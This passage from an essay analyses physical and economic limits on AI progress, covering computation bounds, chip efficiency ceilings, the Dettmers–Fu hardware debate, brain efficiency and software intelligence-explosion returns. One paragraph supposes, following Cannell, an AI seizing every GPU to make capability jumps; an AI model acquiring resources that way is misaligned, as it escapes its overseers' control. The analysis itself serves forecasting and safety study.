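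This limit concerns the energy a machine contains, whereas Landauer's concerns the energy it turns into heat. A joule kept in the machine can support 3 × 10³³ operations per second indefinitely, while a joule used to erase bits at room temperature is enough for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures and can be used only once.

### Storage and Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits these laws place on an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²), so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

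The memory of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer depends on how many distinguishable states its matter and energy can take. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the memory in bits. Lloyd estimated it at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits by treating the whole kilogram as radiation. Each bit could then flip about 10¹⁹ times a second.

A more general limit comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. Anything with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

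2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, about 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate. The gap is so large because only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd calculates that it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most about 10³² operations, and nobody knows whether anyone could program it.

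Adding mass to the litre raises the bound until the litre becomes a black hole, at about seven times the mass of the Earth and roughly 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits. No litre of space can hold more, because the maximum depends on a region's surface area rather than its volume. Garner and Vedral (2016) use this rule, called the holographic principle, in *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility*.

Lloyd never expected anyone to build the ultimate laptop. All of its matter would have to turn into energy, so its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which he compares to "a thermonuclear explosion". Its operators would need complete control over this plasma. They would also have to remove errors, and erasing each wrong bit takes kT ln 2 of energy even in a reversible machine. The laptop could radiate the errors away fast enough only if fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong.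 Even then, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, about the total output of the Sun. Lloyd took this as a reason to run the machine well below its maximum speed.

His version for ordinary matter is more modest. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if a large share of them each stored one bit and flipped 10¹⁵ times a second, the machine could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Getting data in and out would be a serious problem, because reading even 10²³ bits through a single channel at 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years. Small quantum computers were already storing bits on single atoms in 2000, and they flipped those bits at the maximum speed for the tiny energies involved.

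Gravity may lower the physical limits on computation. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives limits that are three orders of magnitude below Lloyd's when the ultimate laptop works in parallel, and nine when it works one step at a time. Physicists have no agreed theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, so neither set of figures is final.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that the whole universe accounts for about 10¹²⁰ operations since the beginning of time, on about 10⁹⁰ bits of matter. Garner and Vedral calculate that using all the energy in the universe to erase bits at 3 kelvin would erase about 10⁹² of them. Lloyd's number of operations is 28 orders of magnitude larger because a reversible machine can reuse the same energy.

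### Delays inside a large machine

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. The table gives the shortest possible delay across machines of different sizes, and the work a single H100 chip, at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, could do during that delay.

| Distance | One-way delay | FLOP by one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 100,000 |
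| Across a data centre (300 m) | 1 microsecond | 1 billion |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 67 trillion |
| Earth to the Sun (150 million km) | 8.3 minutes | 500,000 trillion |

Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so real delays are longer than the physical minimum. A message sent through fibre to the far side of the Earth takes about 100 milliseconds.

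Delays matter far more if the parts of a machine constantly need each other's latest results than if they can work separately for long periods. Lloyd measures the delay by how many times a bit could flip while a signal crosses the machine. For the ultimate laptop the number is about ten billion, so it would have to do most of its work in parallel. In a machine that stretched from the Earth to the Sun, a signal could make at most 87 round trips a day between the two ends.

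A brain gives a rough idea of how large a single mind could be. Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second, so they take a millisecond or more to cross the brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine that wide could think at human speed with its parts in about as close contact as the two sides of a brain. To keep the same contact while thinking 1,000 times faster, like the AI physicist in Loosemore's example, the machine would have to fit within 300 metres. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 30 centimetres.

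Fast minds therefore have to be compact. A planet-sized computer could do an enormous amount of thinking, but at high speed it would work more like a scientific community than one person. This wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion if AI research divides easily among many minds. It would slow any part of the research in which each result depends on the one before.

Physics also rules out singular growth, which by Ord's theorem requires generation times to shrink towards zero. Each loop needs at least one operation, and with finite energy E no operation can take less than πħ/2E. This minimum is too short to have any other practical effect. Even the microsecond a signal needs to cross a data centre is trivial compared with the length of a training run. Super-exponential growth could continue for many doublings before it came near these limits.

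### Which limits would need new physics

Engineers can still improve all four quantities within the known laws of physics. The last column of the table lists what those laws forbid.

| Quantity | Possible within known physics | Would need new physics |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per operation | Erase fewer bits, run more slowly, or work in colder surroundings | Erasing a random bit for less than kT ln 2 |
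| Operations per second per joule | Put more of the machine's energy to work, since nearly all of it is locked up in mass | Exceeding 2E/πħ |
| Storage in a given space | Use one atom per bit instead of many | Exceeding Bekenstein's bound |
| Signal delay | Pack parts more closely and send signals at nearly the speed of light | Signals faster than light |

Engineers could almost entirely avoid the limit on heat per operation by making computation reversible. They can approach the other three limits but not exceed them.

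The history of the subject is a reason to be careful about what counts as a limit. "All of the first answers have been misleading", Landauer wrote in 1994. In the 1950s, physicists commonly assumed that every logical step had to release about kT of heat. They made similar assumptions about sending a bit along a wire and measuring a particle. In each case they had assumed that no method could use less energy than a familiar one. In *Information is Physical*, Landauer concluded that there is no minimum energy that a computation must expend per step.

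These corrections all came from within known physics. Bennett found a way of computing that obeys the second law but isn't subject to Landauer's limit. AI systems might well find more such methods, so a limit that rests on how computers work today deserves less trust than one that follows from the second law or the speed of light. New physics might lift a limit, but it might also lower one, as the work on gravity suggests.

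### Whether limits this high matter

Critics object that such bounds are too high to constrain anything practical. Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is about 30 orders of magnitude above the New Carlisle data centre's 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The gap is about 100 doublings, or perhaps 90 if each FLOP takes a thousand elementary operations.

The bounds also give no information about how fast an AI could improve itself. A forum post called *What are the limits of superintelligence?* tries to judge that speed by listing physical limits. One commenter correctly replied that the post makes a fairly convincing case that limits exist, but has no strong arguments about how fast or how far improvement could go. Lloyd had to assume a growth rate to estimate when computers might match the ultimate laptop. If they kept doubling in power every two years, which he thought highly unlikely,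 they would need about 250 years.

The objection is much weaker against Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that conventional chips are only about twenty doublings away from it. Once chips reach it, more irreversible computation needs proportionally more energy, as Hawkins assumed. Reversible chips could go further, but if they have to run slowly to save energy, growth would depend on how many chips factories can make.

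## How much room is left in chips, and whether the brain is near the limit

The estimate that conventional chips are about twenty doublings from Landauer's limit comes from comparing the limit with the energy efficiency of chips in early 2025, which Davidson and colleagues put at roughly 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Assuming 10 bit erasures per FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. That is three million times as high, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude, or between 21 and 22 doublings.

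The starting figure depends on the number format. AI chips can work with 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers, and shorter numbers are less precise but need fewer circuits and less energy. Davidson and colleagues assumed 8-bit numbers for the limit. Nvidia's newest AI chip in 2026 is the Rubin GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI). According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of them and perform 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit FLOP a second. That is 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so the 2025 figure was slightly high, and about 6.6 orders of magnitude remain.

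Leading AI chips have become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that pace they would reach Landauer's limit in about 45 years. But the technology behind today's chips will probably stop improving long before that.

### The ceiling for present technology

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors compute by charging and discharging one another through tiny wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. They added up the energy that a chip turns into heat during one operation:

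energy per FLOP = QN + CLNV²

QN is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches. CLNV² is the energy used to charge the wires between transistors, where C is the capacitance per metre of wire (the charge each metre stores per volt), L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. N appears in both terms because each switch charges at least one wire.

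Every factor is hard to reduce beyond some point. A transistor has to hold its bit against random thermal motion, so the middle of the estimated range for Q is about 60 times Landauer's minimum. The simplest circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at each step, so N is at least 30. Real chips also need circuits to direct the work, and Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier.

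Wire capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage would save more, because halving it cuts the energy needed to charge a wire by three quarters. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and in theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts. At that voltage, though, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel out the energy saved. Ho and colleagues assume that the lowest workable voltage is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

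At the middle of these ranges, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per 4-bit operation. Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that drew each factor at random from its range, and the typical ceiling was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their length, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower. That is still about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could improve by between 50-fold and 1,000-fold.

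The table compares their ceiling with Nvidia's figures for a Rubin data centre, in FLOP per joule.

| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, 2026 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Estimated CMOS ceiling | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Room left | 180-fold | 170-fold | 340-fold |

The room left is roughly seven or eight doublings. This is somewhat less than the gap between the top row and the ceiling, because the top row counts electricity for the whole data centre while the ceiling covers only the chip.

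At 8 bits, the limit that Davidson and colleagues calculated is about 25,000 times higher than this ceiling. The extra energy needed to make each switch reliable accounts for a factor of about 60. Another factor of about 120 comes from the number of switches, since a CMOS chip needs about 1,200 for an 8-bit operation, compared with 10 erasures in the idealized operation. Wires account for most of the rest. None of these factors is a law of nature, and Ho and colleagues left out several technologies that might avoid them: reversible circuits, links that use light, analog computing, carbon nanotubes, and chips that compute inside their own memory.

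Others think the ceiling is much closer. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a set of slides from a US government laboratory, puts conventional CMOS only about a factor of ten from its ultimate limit. That figure covers the energy used by individual devices, so it leaves out savings from designs that need fewer switches. The slides also make a case for reversible chips, which a low ceiling for conventional ones strengthens. Still, a factor of ten is only a little over three doublings. The gap between the two estimates shows that the limit is poorly known.

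Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at Epoch's ceiling, using as much energy as the world did in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit FLOP in a year. That is ten billion times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Energy is also a small part of the cost of computation today. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Manufacturers could make computation several times cheaper by lowering the price of chips, without improving operations per joule. But as chips get cheaper, electricity becomes a larger share of the cost, and the ceiling on operations per joule then limits how much computation a given budget can buy.

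### Moving data and removing heat

Arithmetic uses only part of a chip's energy. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) for a 16-bit operation on current chips, and about 5,000 femtojoules for reading a single bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Their ceiling mostly leaves out the energy used to fetch data, because they counted the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and assumed these were typical.

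Chips move less data by using each number many times after fetching it. This is easy in training but harder when a model generates text, because the chip has to reread the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for every new piece of a word. A Rubin GPU can perform 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit FLOP a second, and its memory can deliver 19.2 trillion bytes a second, or about 38 trillion 4-bit weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a GPU serving one user at a time would use about 0.2 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

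A chip that serves hundreds of users together can apply each model weight to all their requests before fetching the next. A company could therefore run thousands of copies of an AI researcher efficiently on the same chips, while a single copy thinking as fast as possible would leave most of the chips' arithmetic units idle.

Memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory supplies data) has also been growing more slowly than arithmetic speed. By its current specification, Nvidia's Rubin chip has about 2.4 times the bandwidth of its predecessor, Blackwell. Nvidia had announced that it would have nearly three times as much, or 22 trillion bytes a second. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic in training is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell's. To keep its arithmetic units busy, Rubin therefore has to perform about 1,800 operations for every byte it fetches, compared with about 1,250 on Blackwell.

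Heat limits how tightly engineers can pack a machine. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and an H100 gives off 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon. A Rubin data centre uses 2,500 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the other equipment. Stacking memory on top of a processor would shorten the wires, but heat from the lower layers would have to escape through the upper ones. The Sandia slides warn of "severe limits" on how much performance can fit into a given space.

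These limits apply to density, not total computation. Rubin's trays are entirely liquid-cooled, and the water can enter at 45°C, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. In most climates, water that warm can lose its heat to the outside air without refrigeration. A company that cannot pack chips more closely can still spread them over a larger building. The extra distance mainly affects minds that have to think very fast.

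### Dettmers and Fu on the end of hardware gains

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed widely used methods for running models with numbers stored in fewer bits. He thinks the useful gains in hardware are nearly over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that any computer has to bring information together and combine it. Smaller transistors make combining information more efficient, but the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Engineers could easily add far more arithmetic units, he says, but memory could not supply them with data.

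In his account, GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later progress came from features that designers can add only once, such as circuits specialized for multiplying tables of numbers, fast memory stacked beside the processor, and shorter number formats, which went from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. He expected that improvements in how chips work together in a rack would run out in 2026 or 2027. He believes that steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply this growth at little extra cost, so without them he saw "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

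Number formats are his strongest example. They went from 16 bits to 4 in two halvings, and only two more are possible, because those would bring them down to a single bit.

Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU programs at Together AI, replied a week later that companies are wasting most of the performance they already have. He said that leading training runs often reach only about 20 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, and that inference often reaches less than 10 percent (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Using the chips fully in training would give a fivefold gain, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit training doubles the theoretical speed of a Rubin GPU. Together these would give a tenfold gain, the same as Fu expects from designing software and hardware together. He added that the models of late 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so they did not yet reflect what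 newer chips make possible.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects even more from joint design. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he argues that doubling efficiency in one place after another can add up to a hundredfold gain, and that this matters more than faster chips.

But Fu's reply doesn't refute most of Dettmers's argument about physics. Chips cannot run at more than 100 percent of their theoretical speed, so better use of them is one more gain that engineers can make only once. Idle arithmetic units are also often waiting for data from memory. When the two debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed memory movement and Fu stressed unused performance, which are partly the same problem. They disagree about how much of the waiting clever programming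 can remove.

Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrived within months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported the launch in January 2026, with 3.5 times Blackwell's speed in 4-bit training. Rubin has only 1.6 times as many transistors, so most of the gain came from using them better or running them faster. On this measure, Dettmers was wrong that the last generation of significant GPU improvements had already come.

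Dettmers looks much closer to the truth when performance is measured with 16-bit numbers. A Rubin data centre performs 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule. An H100, announced four years earlier, performs 1.4 × 10¹², not counting the electricity used by the rest of its data centre. Even if only half of the electricity in a Rubin data centre reached the GPUs, the gain per GPU over those four years would be 2.3-fold, compared with nearly fourfold at the historical rate of 40 percent a year. Rubin is slower than Blackwell at one kind of 64-bit arithmetic used in science. Much of the recent progress has come from specializing in short numbers, as Dettmers described, and designers cannot keep doing that.

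Fu was right about the lag between chips and models. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang said OpenAI trained its Astra model on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia had announced Blackwell two and a half years earlier, in March 2024, so Rubin's effect on models may not show until 2027 or later. The plateau that Dettmers expected did not appear in METR's time horizons, which rose faster in 2026 than before. But software may explain much of that rise, so it isn't good evidence about hardware.

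### Cannell on the efficiency of the brain

Dettmers also thinks evolution has taken the human brain to its physical limit. A pregnant woman has to supply energy to two brains, and he argues that her gut could not absorb enough food if brains were larger. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes on LessWrong, argues more generally that if the brain is already close to the best that practical hardware can do, better hardware cannot quickly make AI vastly more capable unless it is exotic.

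Any such comparison needs an estimate of how much the brain computes, and nobody knows this with much confidence. Cannell estimates that the brain sends about 10¹⁴ signals a second across synapses, the connections between neurons, using 10 watts. He thinks a GPU might need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to match this, because most synapses are silent at any moment, while a GPU usually calculates every connection in a network. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the 32 years that Cannell uses for a lifetime of training, this comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

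The usual figure for the whole brain's power use is 20 watts. Depending on which figures one combines, the brain performs between 5 × 10¹² and 10¹⁵ operations per joule. A Rubin data centre performs 1.4 × 10¹³ with 4-bit numbers, which is already within that range, near the bottom. Chips compare much less well with the brain on memory. Cannell estimates that the brain stores about 10 trillion bytes. Holding that much in fast memory would take 35 Rubin GPUs, whose share of the data centre's power would be nearly 90 kilowatts.

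Cannell was answering Yudkowsky, who had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. His arithmetic is reasonable. At 10 watts and 10¹⁴ signals a second, each signal uses 10⁻¹³ joules. One half-millionth of that is enough energy for about 70 erasures at Landauer's minimum.

Cannell replies that no practical machine could work that close to the minimum, because for each signal it must reliably read from memory, multiply, add and write to memory. A reversible computer might get that close, but only by being slower, larger, more fragile or dependent on rare materials. He claims that the brain is near the point where a design can improve in one respect only by getting worse in another, not that it is near the thermodynamic limit. He thinks chips are approaching the same point, so a sudden hardware gain of many orders of magnitude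 would need something like nanotechnology. He considers such nanotechnology mostly unrealistic, because biological cells are already about as good as tiny machines can be.

Error rates matter less to this dispute than they seem to. In Landauer's model, a switch that fails once in 10²⁰ times gives off 46 kT. Ten such switches at body temperature would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the brain uses 50,000 times as much for each signal. Neural networks also tolerate far more errors than ordinary programs do. A failure rate of one in a thousand would need only about 7 kT per switch, which cuts the energy by a further factor of almost seven. If the brain used energy only for arithmetic, it would be far from any limit on either reversible or irreversible computing.

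Cannell's case is much stronger on wiring. With the capacitance that Ho and colleagues give for present chips, sending one bit one millimetre at 0.7 volts uses about 10⁻¹³ joules. The brain uses as much for an entire signal, and many of its signals travel further than a millimetre. The brain saves energy by storing memories in the synapses, where it uses them, whereas a GPU has to fetch its weights from separate memory.

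But physics allows better wires than those on present chips. At the most optimistic capacitance and voltage that Ho and colleagues consider, a millimetre of wire would use 500 times less energy. Light can also carry signals over longer distances with little loss. Cannell accepts this but objects that optical computers are enormous, which is a much less serious drawback in a data centre than in a skull. This suggests that the brain is excellent for its size and power supply, but that machines with different constraints could probably beat its energy efficiency by one or two orders of magnitude without reversible computing. Epoch's ceiling on CMOS efficiency supports this, since it allows an 8-bit operation to use a little under 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about a hundredth of what the brain uses per signal. But the Sandia slides put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic higher, at about the energy the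 brain uses each time a synapse fires.

A different objection is that the efficiency of brain tissue doesn't determine how capable a mind is. Chimpanzee brains are made of much the same tissue as human brains and are about a third of the size. If both are close to the best that cells can do, then species near that limit can still differ enormously in what they can achieve. Cannell agrees that human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer. He attributes the difference to language, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations, and he thinks a transition like that can happen only once.

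That last step is doubtful. People can pass on only what they put into words or demonstrate, so much of an expert's skill dies with the expert. An AI company can take a few minutes to copy everything a model has learned. No one knows whether this would matter as much as language did, but it is the same kind of change, and it needs no improvement in energy per operation.

### More power than a skull can use

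Even if Cannell is right that no machine will ever do more thinking per joule than a brain, a data centre can use far more power than a brain. The brain is limited to about 20 watts because the body has to find the food to power it and get rid of the heat. The New Carlisle data centre uses 1.1 gigawatts, as much as 55 million brains. If its machines matched the brain's efficiency, the site could run more researchers than most countries have people, and they could work without sleep.

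Speed would be affordable too. If energy use rose in proportion to speed, a mind thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person would draw 20 kilowatts. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that American industry paid in 2023, its electricity would cost $2 an hour. The real cost might be higher, because an already efficient design usually needs more energy per operation to run faster. Cannell thinks brains trade away speed to save energy in this way. Even at 100 times the cost, the electricity for 1,000 hours of expert thought would be $200.

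Present machines are a long way from this. But the calculation shows that even if the claim about the brain is right, it would not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. It would remove most of the contribution from better chips, so growth would have to come from better software or from more chips and electricity. Hawkins's claim that exponential growth needs exponentially growing resources would then hold for the hardware.

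In a separate argument in 2023, Cannell estimated that the world had under a million high-end GPUs, which could together perform at most about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He also estimated that training a human-level system would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each further jump in capability would take ten times more than the last. An AI that seized every GPU could make about three such jumps in a week at the low estimate, and not even one at the high estimate. This limit was reasonable, but it has risen quickly. New Carlisle alone can now perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

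### How long a chip generation takes

Cannell notes that the lead time for a new GPU is months or years. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and launched Rubin in January 2026, with systems due in the second half of the year. In late 2026 the company describes Rubin as available and "ramping into full production". A new generation appears about every two years. Engineers begin each design before they have finished the last, so each generation takes longer than that to develop.

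The work starts with architects, who decide what the chip should do well. Engineers then write out its logic, test it in simulation and turn it into a layout of billions of transistors. The factory makes a set of masks, which carry the pattern for each layer, and then builds up the layers. This takes several months, because each layer has to be finished before the next can begin. Afterwards the manufacturer cuts out the chips, joins them to their memory, tests them and assembles them into racks. The customer also needs a building with enough power and cooling. If the first chips have a serious fault, the engineers have to correct the design and repeat much of this process.

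AI can save the most time in chip design, before manufacturing begins. Engineers write logic, search for faults and arrange circuits on computers, so AI systems can try many designs at once and check them automatically. They could also design chips specialized for a single model, which might remove some of the tenfold overhead that Ho and colleagues found in the H100. Better checking would also make it less likely that a chip has to be manufactured again to fix a fault.

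In the factory, AI can find the causes of defects faster and choose more informative experiments, but it cannot make a layer of material form instantly. Dettmers goes further and says that even a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacture or testing of fast memory. He is right about the time engineers spend waiting for a physical process to finish, but AI could shorten the time they spend analysing results and deciding what to try next.

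Suppose a chip generation takes two years to design and one year to manufacture, assemble and install. AI that designed chips instantly would shorten the total from three years to one, and further improvements in its design ability would save no more time. If each generation doubled energy efficiency, one generation a year would deliver the seven or eight doublings left in CMOS in seven or eight years, compared with about 15 years at the current pace. Companies could go faster by starting new generations before finishing the old ones, as Nvidia does now, but they would then begin each design before seeing how the previous chip performed.

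## Software self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips

A new generation of chips takes years to develop, but a company can run better software on the chips it already has. If hardware improves slowly, a fast intelligence explosion has to come mostly from software. AI systems would then have to speed up software research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The condition for acceleration

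Jones's equation for research, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), relates the growth of software efficiency A to research labour L. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The extra labour multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which researchers usually write as

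r = λ/β > 1

This ratio, r, measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Without duplicated effort (λ = 1), r equals 1/β, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much work as the one before. At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 89 percent as long as the last one (1.78/2). At r = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 119 percent as long. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

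| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 256 years | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 71% | 8 days | 1.7 years |

At r = 0.8, software still improves about a thousandfold (ten doublings), but each doubling takes longer than the last. Duplicated effort weakens any acceleration without changing the value of r above which progress accelerates. If duplication lowers λ to 0.6 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last.

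To estimate r, researchers look for a period in which efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, and divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, r is log 3/log 2, or about 1.6. The weakness of this method is that humans did the research in those periods, and their stock of chips kept growing, so some of the progress may have come from having extra chips for experiments.

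### Estimates from the history of software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that r was between 1 and 4 and concluded that an acceleration on fixed hardware was plausible. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how large this acceleration might be.

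Davidson and Houlden began with computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to design for. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of this figure to three times it.

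Each of these adjustments changes r by more than 0.2, the gap between the final estimate and the threshold, and several are largely guesses. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate because about 58 percent of the range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they used.

Forethought's simulations start when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In a simple version of the model, this 900-fold increase in research labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 15. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate work and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 5.5. After comparing this with other methods, including a survey of five AI researchers, Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2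 to 32 for the speedup, with 8 in the middle.

They estimate about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. Three years of progress at the recent pace is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. They warn that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers."

The 60 percent figure is only weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. They assume that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it did before. An initial speed-up of more than six would be enough, even if the pace then stayed constant, and about 60 percent of their range for the initial speed-up lies above six. The later acceleration is weak at their middle values, which allow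 for both duplicated work and the fixed supply of chips for experiments. Each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the last, so the pace would need twenty doublings to double, even without a ceiling on software. (Forethought's retraining paper allowed a stronger acceleration, with the pace doubling after about five.)

Research could therefore speed up a lot when AI takes it over, even if r is below 1. The speed-up could bring several years' progress in one year and then fade.

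### Capability and efficiency

Forethought counts every improvement in software as extra AI labour, which requires treating a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of less capable ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this cannot be right for research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

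Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to progress. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of computation. Capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with fixed chips and a fixed human staff.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit research output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61, where zero would mean that extra work cannot make up for any shortfall. At 0.61, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research output above about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90 percent, the maximum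 is about 370 times.

If only capability improves, AI takes on more and more tasks, but the number of AI researchers stays the same. The company spreads the same computation over more work, and its research slows as ideas get harder to find.

The condition now has two parts, each a ratio of growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort] > 1

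Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. The efficiency returns are the same kind of quantity as r, but Tadepalli mainly uses the efficiency of running finished models, because that determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. Tadepalli estimates from four pooled sources that this efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

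Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons. Given the share of researchers' working hours spent on tasks of each length, one can estimate how much more of their work AI can do as the horizon lengthens. On METR's own tasks, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. These figures give capability returns of 3.45. With the other inputs unchanged, returns would fall below 1 only if horizons took more than about 15 months to double.

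METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, would raise the capability returns further. But those returns are already well above the threshold in Tadepalli's central estimate, so efficiency is the more likely limit.

Each input is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew all six at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent.

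The 49 percent is the share of input combinations that pass the test when the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that it is not a forecast. Different ranges would give a different share, even if nothing about AI had changed. The growth rates also come from different periods, since research staff growth dates largely from late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

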